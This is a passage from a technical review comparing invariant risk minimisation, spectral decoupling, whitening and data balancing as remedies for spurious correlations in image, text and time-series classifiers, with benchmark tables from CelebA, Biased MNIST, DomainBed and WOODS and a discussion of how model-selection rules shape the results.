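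The margin-control losses all had separate settings for the two classes, and ERM did not, so some of their advantage may again come from a shift towards the infrequent class. The Waterbirds results are the clearest hint that the losses do more than this, because a simple shift towards waterbirds would lower accuracy on the rare landbirds over water. But Puli and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, which isn't enough to confirm it.

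### Spectral decoupling as whitening

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that, for a linear model, SD is equivalent to whitening, a common way of preparing data, when the data are centred (every input averages zero) and the target γ is zero.

Whitening rescales and recombines the inputs until each has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with another. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and w the weights. The new inputs are Σ^(−1/2)·x, and weights v = Σ^(1/2)·w on these give exactly the same logits as before. The SD penalty adds up the squared logits, which for centred data is proportional to

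wᵀ·Σ·w = ‖v‖²

This is ordinary weight decay (L2 regularisation) on the new weights, so training a linear model with SD is the same as whitening the inputs and then fitting a logistic regression with weight decay.

The equivalence helps to explain why SD and weight decay behave so differently. In the problem with the oversized spurious input, changing the logit by 1 requires a weight of 0.1 on that input or a weight of 1 on the reliable one. The weight decay penalty is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The SD penalty is the same for both, since it depends only on the change in the logit. The proof does not cover the CelebA variant, which has non-zero targets.

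Holstege and colleagues tested whitening, not SD itself. They trained networks in the usual way, froze them and fitted a new linear classifier to their final features. They weighted the classes equally when fitting the image classifiers and when choosing weight decay, and used no group labels in either step. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features. It beat standardisation, which rescales each input but leaves the correlations between inputs in place, by 23.6 points. Whitening also gave a clear gain on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is a word such as "never", the difference was not statistically significant.

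Every classifier used the same frozen features, so the gains come from weighting those features differently, not from the network learning new ones. Class balancing was also the same for unprocessed and whitened features, so the gain on Waterbirds is harder to attribute to a correction for class imbalance than SD's original result on CelebA is.

Whitening added less to methods that already target spurious correlations. It improved two such methods on Waterbirds, but most other differences in worst-group accuracy were not significant, and one method lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. Whitening can also magnify noise. In a simulation with about as many noise inputs as examples, the simplest form performed poorly because it inflated directions that hardly vary. Holstege and colleagues mainly used a version that limits this inflation.

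### No information about which feature is spurious

The SD loss contains labels and logits but no environments or groups, so it does not distinguish colour from shape. It would treat the two features the same way if their roles were reversed. SD helps when the spurious feature would otherwise dominate. Holstege and colleagues state the same limit for whitening, which assumes that simple, high-variance features are spurious. They suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be simple in this sense, and may even be needed to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

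How much weight the spurious feature keeps depends on how clear the reliable one is. Holstege and colleagues derive the limits for a model with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and more noise inputs than examples. The spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and both features carry random noise of the same variance. Measured by what each adds to the logit, the weights after whitening are:

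| Noise variance | Reliable feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Making the spurious feature larger does not change these figures, so whitening removes the advantage of size. But when the reliable feature is noisy, the spurious feature still adds information about the training labels, so the classifier keeps using it. The penalty on the logits does not depend on whether that information holds outside the training data.

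SD can also do harm when the dominant feature is the reliable one. *Gradient Starvation* points out that starvation then helps, because it keeps the network from picking up weaker features that would lead to overfitting. If a network already recognises cows by their shape, encouraging it to learn more predictive features may lead it to use the grass in the background as well.

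## What happened when both methods were compared on common and rare groups?

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed or studied a single method, each with its own networks and tuning. Shrestha and colleagues argue that such results are hard to compare because protocols differ between papers and some researchers tune to the test set. In their 2021 study, they trained an ERM baseline and seven methods for reducing bias, including IRMv1 and SD, using the same network architecture and the same rule for choosing hyperparameters for every method. The three datasets were CelebA, GQA-OOD and Biased MNIST, a new collection of digit images with seven spurious features.

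| Dataset | Measure | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | accuracy on blond men | 42.8 | close to ERM | 73.3 |
| Biased MNIST | accuracy | 42.0 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| GQA-OOD | mean of head and tail accuracy | 44.8 | 47.2 | 46.9 |

SD's gain on CelebA is the only large one. IRMv1 beat ERM only on GQA-OOD, and only with one of the several ways Shrestha and colleagues divided the data. The CelebA and GQA-OOD scores come from one run each.

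### CelebA group by group

Shrestha and colleagues report accuracy for each combination of hair colour and gender. Three of the four groups changed a lot under SD:

| Group | Share of training images (%) | ERM (%) | SD (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.9 | 42.8 | 73.3 | +30.5 |
| Blond women | 14.1 | 83.3 | 96.6 | +13.3 |
| Non-blond women | 44.0 | 95.9 | 88.0 | −7.9 |

Non-blond men, the remaining 41% of the images, lost only about 2 points.

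Of the 180 blond men in the test set, SD recognised 132 and ERM 77. A gain of this size is unlikely to be due to the seed, because ERM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs in Seo and Han's experiments.

If both genders count equally, accuracy on the blond class rises by 22 points and accuracy on the non-blond class falls by 5. But men make up only 6% of the blond people in the training data. If every image counts equally, accuracy on the blond class rises by 14 points, from 81.0% to 95.3%, and accuracy on the non-blond class still falls by about 5.

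In 10,000 photos with the same mix of groups as the training data, SD would correctly label 26 more blond men and 187 more blond women than ERM. But it would mislabel 348 more non-blond women and about 80 more non-blond men, so average accuracy would fall by about 2 points. Among women the network labels blond, the share who are blond would drop from 87% to 72%.

### Could a moved threshold explain the gain?

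SD raised accuracy in both blond groups and lowered it in both non-blond groups. Lowering the threshold for labelling someone blond would have the same effect. If the network had only come to rely less on gender, it would have labelled fewer women blond, and accuracy on non-blond women should have risen. Instead, it fell by 7.9 points.

The sizes of the changes allow a rough test. Suppose the logits in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Lowering ERM's threshold by 0.56 standard deviations would then bring accuracy on non-blond women down to 88.0%, the level that SD reached. The estimates for the two blond groups at that threshold are:

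| Group | ERM (%) | ERM with lower threshold, estimated (%) | SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 42.8 | 65 | 73.3 |
| Blond women | 83.3 | 94 | 96.6 |
| Non-blond women | 95.9 | 88 | 88.0 |

On this estimate, a threshold shift accounts for about 22 of the 30.5 points that SD gained on blond men. With a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, the shift would raise accuracy on blond men to about 70% and account for nearly 28 points. The rest could come from better features, or from logits that are more spread out in some groups than in others.

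With spectral decoupling, the accuracy gap between blond women and blond men shrank from 40.5 to 23.3 points, mainly because blond women were already close to 100% and had less room to improve. The smaller gap is not good evidence that the classifier relies less on gender, because under the normal model the two groups' average logits are 1.15 standard deviations apart with ERM and 1.20 with spectral decoupling. Among people who aren't blond, the accuracy gap between men and women grew by about 6 points.

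The settings also made such a shift more likely, because the two target logits, which were the same as in the original CelebA experiment with SD, pull predictions towards "blond". With saved logits from the ERM network, one could move its threshold and compare the groups directly, which would settle the question.

### Why IRMv1 did not move

For CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues used the four groups as IRM's environments and set the penalty weight λ to 1. Neither choice gives IRMv1 much chance to remove the model's reliance on gender.

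Each group has only one label. Once the network is fairly confident about the training images in a group, scaling up its logits lowers the loss a little further, and IRMv1 penalises the square of this remaining gradient. The easiest way for the network to reduce the penalty is to become even more confident, whichever features it uses. If every image in a group has a logit of 5 on the correct side, the squared gradient is 0.0011 and the ordinary loss is 0.0067. At λ = 1, the penalty is about a sixth of the loss, and both are close to zero.

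The penalty weight on the other two datasets was only 0.01. In the simplified version of Colored MNIST, the penalty weight λ had to exceed about 19.5 before a predictor using shape alone beat one using colour alone. Penalties are not directly comparable across datasets, so these small weights may have been the best available. But they make the study a weak test of what a strong invariance penalty would do, and it is not surprising that IRMv1 performed similarly to ERM on CelebA.

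### Balancing the data instead

SD should also be compared with simpler remedies for rare groups. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied balancing the data, either by deleting images from the larger classes or groups or by drawing images from the smaller ones more often during training. Balancing classes requires only the class labels, while balancing groups also requires knowing each image's spurious feature.

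In CelebA, deleting non-blond images until the classes are equal leaves 48,534 of the 162,770 training images. Balancing the groups leaves only 5,548, because every group must be cut to 1,387 images, the number of blond men. Seo and Han repeated both procedures, with three runs of each. They then used their class-specific scaling to shift each network's threshold and computed the network's robust coverage.

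| Training | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Same, threshold shifted (%) | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all images | 34.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Classes balanced by deletion | 65.7 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Groups balanced by deletion | 87.8 | 88.3 | 83.6 |

Class balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 31 points, about as much as SD did in the study by Shrestha and colleagues. It needed no new loss function and lowered average accuracy by only one point, from 95.5% to 94.5%. The two studies may have used different networks and training schedules, so the similar gains do not show that the methods are equally good. But because class balancing can produce a gain this large, a 30-point gain on blond men is not strong evidence that a network has learned better features.

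Most of the gain from class balancing also seems to come from the threshold. When each network uses the best threshold for its worst group, the class-balanced network has worst-group accuracy 2 points below ERM's, and its robust coverage is lower too. Group balancing keeps an advantage of 5.5 points in worst-group accuracy but hardly any in robust coverage.

Seo and Han improved the ERM network further, without changing the features it had learned, by giving different kinds of image different thresholds. They sorted the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's features, found the best class-specific scaling for each cluster, and applied it to the test images in that cluster. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.2%, about a point below Group DRO's 88.4%. Unlike Group DRO, the clustering method needs group labels only for validation images.

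Balancing can also fail, depending on where the rare group lies. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of balancing classes: deleting examples from the larger class, drawing the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class's errors more weight in the loss. They fine-tuned large pretrained networks on each dataset until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

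On CelebA, deletion improved worst-group accuracy. The other two methods improved it at first, but it then collapsed and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With more frequent drawing, the network trains on each image of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each image of a non-blond person, so over a long training run it can memorise those few images. Stopping at the right time seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing that time well may require group labels.

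On Waterbirds, deleting images from the more common class reduced worst-group accuracy. Cutting landbirds by a factor of 3.31 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured over water. In CelebA, the rare group belongs to the less common class, so it loses no images. Deletion can therefore help the less common class while harming a rare group within the more common one.

LaBonte and colleagues tested a combined method that deleted only part of the larger class, then drew the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. It beat all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not beat plain deletion.

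### Biased MNIST

Biased MNIST does not have the class imbalance that complicates CelebA, and it has many more shortcuts. The task is to recognise a digit from 0 to 9 in a larger picture. In training, each digit tends to appear with particular features, such as a certain colour, size, background texture and nearby letters.

In the 2021 study, SD and IRMv1 both scored slightly below ERM but far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested do not scale to several forms of bias at once.

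The same three researchers tested SD again on a harder version in *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022). This version has six spurious features, each matching the digit in 95% of the 50,000 training images. In the test set, each feature matches 10% of the time, as expected by chance with ten digits. The researchers chose the hyperparameters using a validation set that is also free of the correlations. This should have favoured SD, because tuning could select settings that reduce reliance on the spurious features.

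Over five runs, spectral decoupling scored 37.1% and ERM 36.8%. The standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.7 points, so the difference is well within the variation between runs. In the next table, the majority group contains the test images in which the named feature matches the digit as it usually does in training, and the minority group contains the rest.

| Feature | ERM, majority (%) | ERM, minority (%) | SD, majority (%) | SD, minority (%) |
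|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit size | 87.2 | 31.3 | 83.4 | 32.0 |
| Digit colour | 78.5 | 32.1 | 76.9 | 32.7 |
| Background texture | 76.1 | 32.4 | 76.7 | 32.7 |
| Texture colour | 41.9 | 36.3 | 42.3 | 36.6 |
| Nearby letters | 46.7 | 35.7 | 48.3 | 35.8 |
| Letter colour | 45.7 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 35.9 |

Spectral decoupling never raised minority accuracy by more than 0.7 points. For digit size, the gap between majority and minority shrank from 55.9 to 51.4 points, but 3.8 of those 4.5 points came from lower accuracy on the majority. For the letters and their colour, the gap grew slightly.

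The failure occurred even though the digit's shape is fully reliable here, unlike in Colored MNIST. The SD loss favoured shape in the earlier calculation, which had one shortcut and a reliable shape.

If the six shortcut features vary independently, all six match the digit in 74% of the training images, and at least four match in 99.8%. A network could therefore classify almost every training image correctly by combining these features, without using the digit's shape. Only about 110 of the 50,000 training images have three or more features that don't match, compared with 99.9% of the test images.

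When several shortcuts together already give nearly every training image a comfortable margin, SD's penalty may do little to make the model also learn the shape. This would explain the result, but the researchers did not test it.

Predictive Group Invariance (PGI) did better with the same type of network. It penalises differences between the network's predictions for common and rare groups within each class. PGI scored 48.6% and raised accuracy on digits of unusual size from 31.3% to 43.8%, but it needed labels for the spurious features. Such labels do not guarantee success, since Group DRO also had them and scored only 19.2%.

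The number of groups is a likely difficulty for Group DRO. Images belong to the same group if they share the same digit and the same value of all six features. With ten digits and ten values for each feature, there are ten million possible groups but only 50,000 images. About 37,000 of the images would fall into the ten groups where all six features match the digit, and many of the other groups would contain one image or none. A method that concentrates on the worst group may therefore give most weight to a few individual images.

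### Two more image datasets and another architecture

*OccamNets* also compares SD with ERM on COCO-on-Places, which puts objects such as buses and birds in front of backgrounds that are linked to the object in training. It has nine classes, 7,200 training images and three test sets. Accuracies over five runs were:

| Test backgrounds | ERM (%) | SD (%) | PGI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the object as in training | 84.9 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
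| New | 53.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Familiar, but not linked to the object | 35.6 | 35.4 | 42.7 |

SD made no clear difference on any test set. With PGI, accuracy rose by 7.1 points where the usual link was broken and fell by 7.4 points where it held.

The other dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), contains 1,941 training photos of six activities in typical settings, such as climbing on rock. The test photos show the same activities in different settings, such as climbing on snowy slopes. The training set has no examples that break the pattern. Both ERM and SD scored 51.3%, but their accuracies for individual classes were far apart:

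| Activity | ERM (%) | SD (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 69.5 | 62.1 | −7.4 |
| Diving | 29.2 | 35.8 | +6.6 |
| Fishing | 39.9 | 51.2 | +11.3 |
| Pole vaulting | 55.5 | 62.4 | +6.9 |
| Racing | 75.6 | 71.6 | −4.0 |
| Throwing | 31.8 | 18.5 | −13.3 |

Results for a single class can be misleading, since fishing showed a gain of 11 points and throwing a loss of 13. Much of this variation comes from the random seed. For fishing, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.2 points over the five runs. Shrestha and colleagues found that the same method on the same network favoured different classes in different runs, even though all started from the same pretrained weights.

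The paper mainly proposes a new architecture, OccamNet. It can answer from an early layer when an image is easy, and training encourages it to use as few parts of the image as possible. Without any extra penalty, OccamNet raised accuracy on Biased MNIST from 36.8% to 65.0% and on COCO-on-Places from 35.6% to 43.4%.

Adding SD to the OccamNet lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 55.2% on Biased MNIST and from 43.4% to 39.4% on COCO-on-Places, but barely changed it on BAR (52.6% and 52.3%). The two methods may conflict, since the OccamNet architecture is biased towards using little of the image while SD is meant to make the network use more features. The experiments do not isolate the cause, but they show that SD's effect depends on the network as well as on the data. The paper did not test IRM.

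### Questions about photographs

On GQA-OOD, Shrestha and colleagues obtained IRMv1's score of 47.2% by using the head and the tail as its two environments.

That division suits IRM well. In the earlier example about roses, "red" is the only head answer, so guessing "red" from the question alone is always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second. No rule that ignores the photo can be optimal in both. IRM's constraint therefore rules out guessing from the question alone, which is the habit the benchmark is designed to expose.

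With finer groupings, IRMv1 scored between 33.8% and 40.4%, 4 to 11 points below ERM. Finer environments contain fewer examples, so their gradients are noisier. An environment that contains mostly one answer also has the same problem as the CelebA groups.

Anyone can compute the head and tail from the training answers, but GQA-OOD also uses this division to score the models. A user who did not know how the model would be scored might well choose a finer grouping, expecting it to help, and end up with a worse model than ERM.

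SD scored 2.1 points higher than ERM and IRMv1 scored 2.4 points higher, which are small gains for single runs. If head and tail accuracy vary independently, and by as much between seeds as Kervadec and colleagues found, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about one point. Both gains are a little over twice that, so they suggest a real improvement but are far from conclusive, especially as 47.2% is the best result from several groupings.

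It is also unclear which questions improved, because Shrestha and colleagues plot tail accuracy but do not give separate numerical scores for the head and tail. A 2.1-point rise in the mean could come from a gain of 2.1 points on both or 4.2 points on either one alone.

### Changing what the tuning rewards

Whether a method such as SD appears useful can depend on how its hyperparameters are chosen. Shrestha and colleagues therefore varied the distribution used for tuning by changing α in their formula Acc(α). They found the methods highly sensitive to the tuning distribution.

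Their CelebA results illustrate why. The changes below compare SD with ERM, using the training shares of the four groups and a loss of 2 points for non-blond men:

| α | What the tuning rewards | Change with SD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean per-group accuracy | +8.5 |
| 0.5 | an intermediate weighting | +0.7 |
| 1 | average accuracy on the training mix | −2.2 |

SD looks better than ERM when α is below about 0.6 and worse when it is above. Someone tuning for ordinary average accuracy would therefore have rejected the settings that gained 30 points on blond men. A tuning rule would select those settings only if it gave extra weight to rare groups, or at least to the infrequent class. Weighting rare groups requires validation images with known gender, but hair-colour labels are enough to weight the infrequent class.

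## Do the gains survive tuning without the test data?

On the recoloured test digits of Colored MNIST, IRM scored 66% and SD 68%. In both cases the researchers picked the settings by looking at test accuracy. Someone planning to use a classifier in a new environment can't do this, because they have no labelled data from that environment. They must choose the penalty weight, the learning rate and the stopping point with training data that contain the spurious correlation.

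### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three rules for choosing among networks trained with different settings. (Both also worked on the paper that introduced IRM.)

- Training-environment selection: set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the network that is most accurate on them.
- Leave-one-out selection: train several times with the same settings, leaving out a different training environment each time. Choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the left-out environments, then retrain on all of them.
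- Test-environment selection: choose the network that is most accurate on examples from the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use test-environment selection to see what a method could achieve, though they don't regard it as a valid benchmark. They allow only 20 evaluations on the test environment, one for the final state of each network, because with unlimited access one could simply train on it.

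Selecting networks by their validation accuracy in the training environments can favour the spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, predicting from colour gives about 85% validation accuracy and predicting from shape gives at most 75%, so this rule selects a network that relies on colour. A larger validation set makes this more certain. If IRM's penalty works in some of the candidate networks, the rule discards those networks.

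Leave-one-out selection doesn't solve the problem here. Colour predicts the label well in both training environments, so a network that learns to use colour in one does well in the other too. With one of the two held out, IRM also has only one environment to train on and nothing to compare it with.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, to compare methods under equal conditions. They tested ERM against eight other methods, including IRM but not SD. They hid one environment of each dataset at a time and trained on the rest, trying 20 random settings for each method and hidden environment. They repeated the whole study twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

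| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM, training selection (%) | IRM, training selection (%) | ERM, test selection (%) | IRM, test selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | collection the photos come from | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
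| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | six visual styles | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With training-environment selection, IRM averages one point below ERM, mostly because of DomainNet. With test-environment selection, it averages 0.3 points above ERM, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM still averages 1.8 points below ERM, so choosing the wrong network doesn't fully explain its poor results there.

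The Colored MNIST average conceals most of what happened, because it covers three hidden environments:

| How often colour agrees with the label in the hidden environment | ERM, training selection (%) | IRM, training selection (%) | ERM, test selection (%) | IRM, test selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

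Only the last row covers the problem that IRM is meant to solve. In the other two rows, the training data includes the environment with reversed colours. Colour therefore agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the training images, so using it does little to reduce ERM's training error. In the last row, IRM's accuracy changes by 55 points depending on the selection rule.

The search did include strong enough penalties. DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight λ on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000, so on average about 11 of 20 trials have a λ above 62, the point at which shape alone beat ERM's mixture of shape and colour in the earlier simplified problem. The score of 65.2% also shows that the candidates included good networks, which training-environment selection did not choose.

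Leave-one-out selection gave 10.0% for both methods in the last row and lowered the scores in the other two rows to between 46% and 50%. In those two rows, a network trained on one environment learns a colour rule that fails in the other environment. Settings under which the network learns almost nothing may then look best, because random guessing is right half the time.

IRM's drop in accuracy on DomainNet looks like a different problem. Accuracy fell in all six styles, including photographs, where it went from 60.6% to 51.5%, and test-environment selection recovered almost none of this. The penalty may have made a task with 345 classes harder to learn. A very small λ would make IRM nearly the same as ERM, but only about one trial in six had a λ below 1, and those trials also needed a good learning rate.

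Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments differ in what the images look like but probably not in how an image relates to its label. This is covariate shift, where the theory gives IRM no advantage over ERM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

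### Later comparisons on the same datasets

In *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested IRM and SD with DomainBed's default settings and a smaller network. They ran 60 trials for each hidden environment and set aside a fifth of the images for validation.

| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.8 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
| VLCS | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
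| Office-Home | 60.6 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 38.8 | 38.4 | 42.0 |
| DomainNet | 35.3 | 30.4 | 36.3 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.6 | 59.7 |

SD beat ERM on four of the five datasets, by more than the reported variation between runs. Of the 23 methods compared, only the paper's own had a higher average. This is a good result for a penalty that needs no environment labels. But these datasets have no single known spurious feature, and the scores are overall accuracies, so the gain could come from less overfitting in general.

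The same group found further support for limiting the logits in *LFME* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trains a separate network on each environment and pulls the main network's logits towards the probabilities these specialists give. Their argument for this resembles the one for SD. A simpler version adds the squared difference between logits and labels to the usual loss. This version is closely related to SD because it pulls the correct class's logit towards 1 and the others towards 0. It performed about as well as established methods.

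IRM has not done better in newer runs. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% on PACS for IRM and 83.8% for ERM. IRM trails most on sketches (71.1% against 77.1%) and matches ERM on photos. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also reports almost equal scores on PACS photos, 95.2% for IRM and 95.1% for ERM. Its networks had already been trained on a large photo collection, which left little room for any method to improve.

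Applying IRM to features that ERM has already learned gives similar results. In *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), IRM and ERM differ by at most 1.6 points on four datasets, but on DomainNet IRM lowers accuracy from 33.5% to 22.7%. Even with test-environment selection, IRM averaged 66.9% across all seven DomainBed datasets in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), against 68.7% for ERM, although it gained ten points on Colored MNIST.

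IB-IRM, which tries to fix IRM by adding the information bottleneck described earlier, also did poorly in a rerun. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), it scored 42.8% on Terra Incognita, compared with 54.1% in the original result and 49.0% for ERM. On Office-Home, IB-IRM scored 58.1% and ERM 67.1%.

Some recent tables contain no new runs. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, reprints DomainBed's published scores for IRM and ERM. Reprinted scores shouldn't count as replications.

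The wildlife dataset iWildCam is a rare test of performance on infrequent classes. It contains photos of 182 species from 324 cameras, with very few photos of some species. Chen and colleagues quote its public leaderboard, where IRM has an accuracy of 59.8% and ERM 71.6%. Macro F1 gives every species the same weight, so it should have revealed a gain on rare species, but IRM scored only 15.1% against 31.0% for ERM.

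### Time series

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, extended this kind of test to data that unfold over time. They compared ERM, IRM, SD and six other methods, again with 20 random settings and three repetitions. With training-environment selection, the accuracies on five real-world datasets were:

| Task | Hidden environment | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
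| Sleep stages from brain recordings | a new machine | 62.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Sleep stages from brain recordings | a new age group | 67.3 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
| Imagined movements from brain recordings | another research group's data | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.4 |
| Signed words from video | new signers | 53.4 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Physical activity from phones and watches | a new device | 84.4 | 82.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | | 66.4 | 62.6 | 66.2 |

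SD and ERM are level on average, though SD is 2.5 points ahead for new age groups and 2.7 behind for new signers. IRM is worse than ERM on all five. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues chose the settings by test accuracy, but still chose the stopping point using training environments, the averages became 68.3% for ERM, 68.8% for SD and 63.2% for IRM. IRM's deficit against ERM grew from 3.8 to 5.1 points, so the selection rule doesn't explain IRM's weakness here either.

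They also built three datasets in the style of Colored MNIST. In the first, Spurious-Fourier, each example is a signal made of a low and a high frequency. The high frequency agrees with the label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. The low frequency agrees 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. The other two datasets use short videos of coloured digits, and the task is to predict whether the current and previous digits add up to an odd or even number. Colour is the spurious feature, as in Colored MNIST. Its reliability differs between videos in one dataset and changes from frame to frame in the other.

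With training-environment selection, all nine methods scored about 10% on all three, which is what a network gets by following the spurious feature. Test-environment selection gave:

| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Fourier | 12.1 | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Coloured digits, different videos | 30.3 | 52.7 | 27.4 |
| Coloured digits, different frames | 28.6 | 50.6 | 31.8 |
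| Average | 23.7 | 54.1 | 23.0 |

IRM's 30-point lead over ERM is less impressive given that random guessing would score 50%. On the two video datasets, IRM seems to have stopped following colour without learning much about the digits. It is clearly better than guessing only on Spurious-Fourier, where it is still far below the 75% that the reliable feature allows.

The selection rule also changes the ranking on a real-data task in WOODS, recognising emotions in conversations. The environments are changes from one emotion to another, many of which are rare. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues selected by average accuracy over the environments, SD scored 58.0%, ERM 57.7% and IRM 55.9%. When they selected by accuracy in the worst environment, IRM scored 58.9%, ERM 56.3% and SD 56.1%. ERM's uncertainty was 1.9 points under the first rule and 2.8 under the second, so neither ranking is certain. The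 reversal resembles what Shrestha and colleagues found on CelebA, where SD's lead depended on how much weight tuning gave to rare groups.

### Why did SD succeed on one set of coloured digits and fail on another?

Spectral decoupling's original score of 68.4% on Colored MNIST came from tuning on the test environment. In the WOODS benchmark it was also tuned on the test environment, but it scored 27.4% and 31.8% on the two coloured-digit tasks and 10.0% on Spurious-Fourier.

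The failure is easier to explain than the success. As with the original Colored MNIST, the network with the lowest SD loss still relies on the spurious feature. Something must have kept the original network from reaching this solution.

The late start of the penalty is one candidate. A search that varies only the weight of the penalty can't reproduce it.

The tasks also differ, because the original network only had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, while the network in WOODS had to recognise two digits in a video, remember the earlier one and work out whether their sum is odd. If colour already gives large logits when the network has hardly begun to learn this, limiting the logits may not be enough. The networks differ too, since those in WOODS must process sequences. WOODS also allowed only the final state of each network, so good results halfway through a run would not have counted if the run later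 deteriorated.

To settle the question, researchers would rerun the experiment with the original digits, network and number of steps. They would give ERM, IRM and SD the same number of tuning trials, and for both penalties they would tune the step at which the penalty starts as well as its weight. They would save every network and apply all the selection rules to the same saved networks, so that only the rule varied. They would then measure the final accuracy on test images that played no part in the selection.

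Researchers could then start the penalty at step 0, replace the network, or switch to the odd-or-even task, changing only one of these at a time. If spectral decoupling fell to the level of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as soon as the penalty started at step 0, the schedule would explain the conflicting results. If it failed only on the harder odd-or-even task, the more likely explanation would be how quickly the network can learn the reliable feature. Testing each network on digits without colour would show whether it had learned that feature.

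### Batch size and the choice of test environment

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examines two further choices that affect IRM's results. One is the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. The original Colored MNIST code used all 50,000 training images at every step. When Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 instead, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.3% for IRMv1, and the average over seven versions of IRM rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. They suggest that training on all the images at once lacks the randomness that helps a network escape poor solutions.

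*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* makes the opposite complaint, that DomainBed's small batches make invariance harder to learn. The two positions are compatible because "small" means different things in each. DomainBed's default for digits is 64 images per environment, and its search goes no higher than 512.

A batch of 64 images may be too small to estimate the IRMv1 penalty reliably. In the simplified version of Colored MNIST, ERM's colour-only predictor has an IRMv1 gradient of 0.087 in the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time. With 64 images, the standard error of that gradient is also 0.087, so a single batch gives little evidence of whether the gradient differs from zero. With 512 images, the standard error is 0.031.

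Zhang and colleagues are also concerned that researchers usually test on a single environment with reversed colours. They tested on 19 environments, in which colour agreed with the label between 5% and 95% of the time. IRM-Game, a variant that combines a separate classifier for each environment, beat IRMv1 on the usual test but did worse where the colours were less strongly reversed or not reversed at all. Over all 19 environments, IRMv1 averaged 67.1% and IRM-Game 65.5%. A network that slightly favours the opposite of the training link between colour and label scores well on a reversed test, although it still uses colour.

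The best and worst of the 19 accuracies were 2 points apart for IRMv1 trained with small batches and 91 points apart for ERM. So when IRMv1 works, it produces a network that mostly ignores colour.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on six other datasets, averaging accuracy over several test environments:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour | 49.2 | 68.3 |
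| Colored FMNIST (clothing) | colour | 49.8 | 68.8 |
| Colored Object | colour | 41.1 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | a digit added to the photo | 40.4 | 61.5 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | hair colour | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| VLCS | surroundings | 63.2 | 62.7 |
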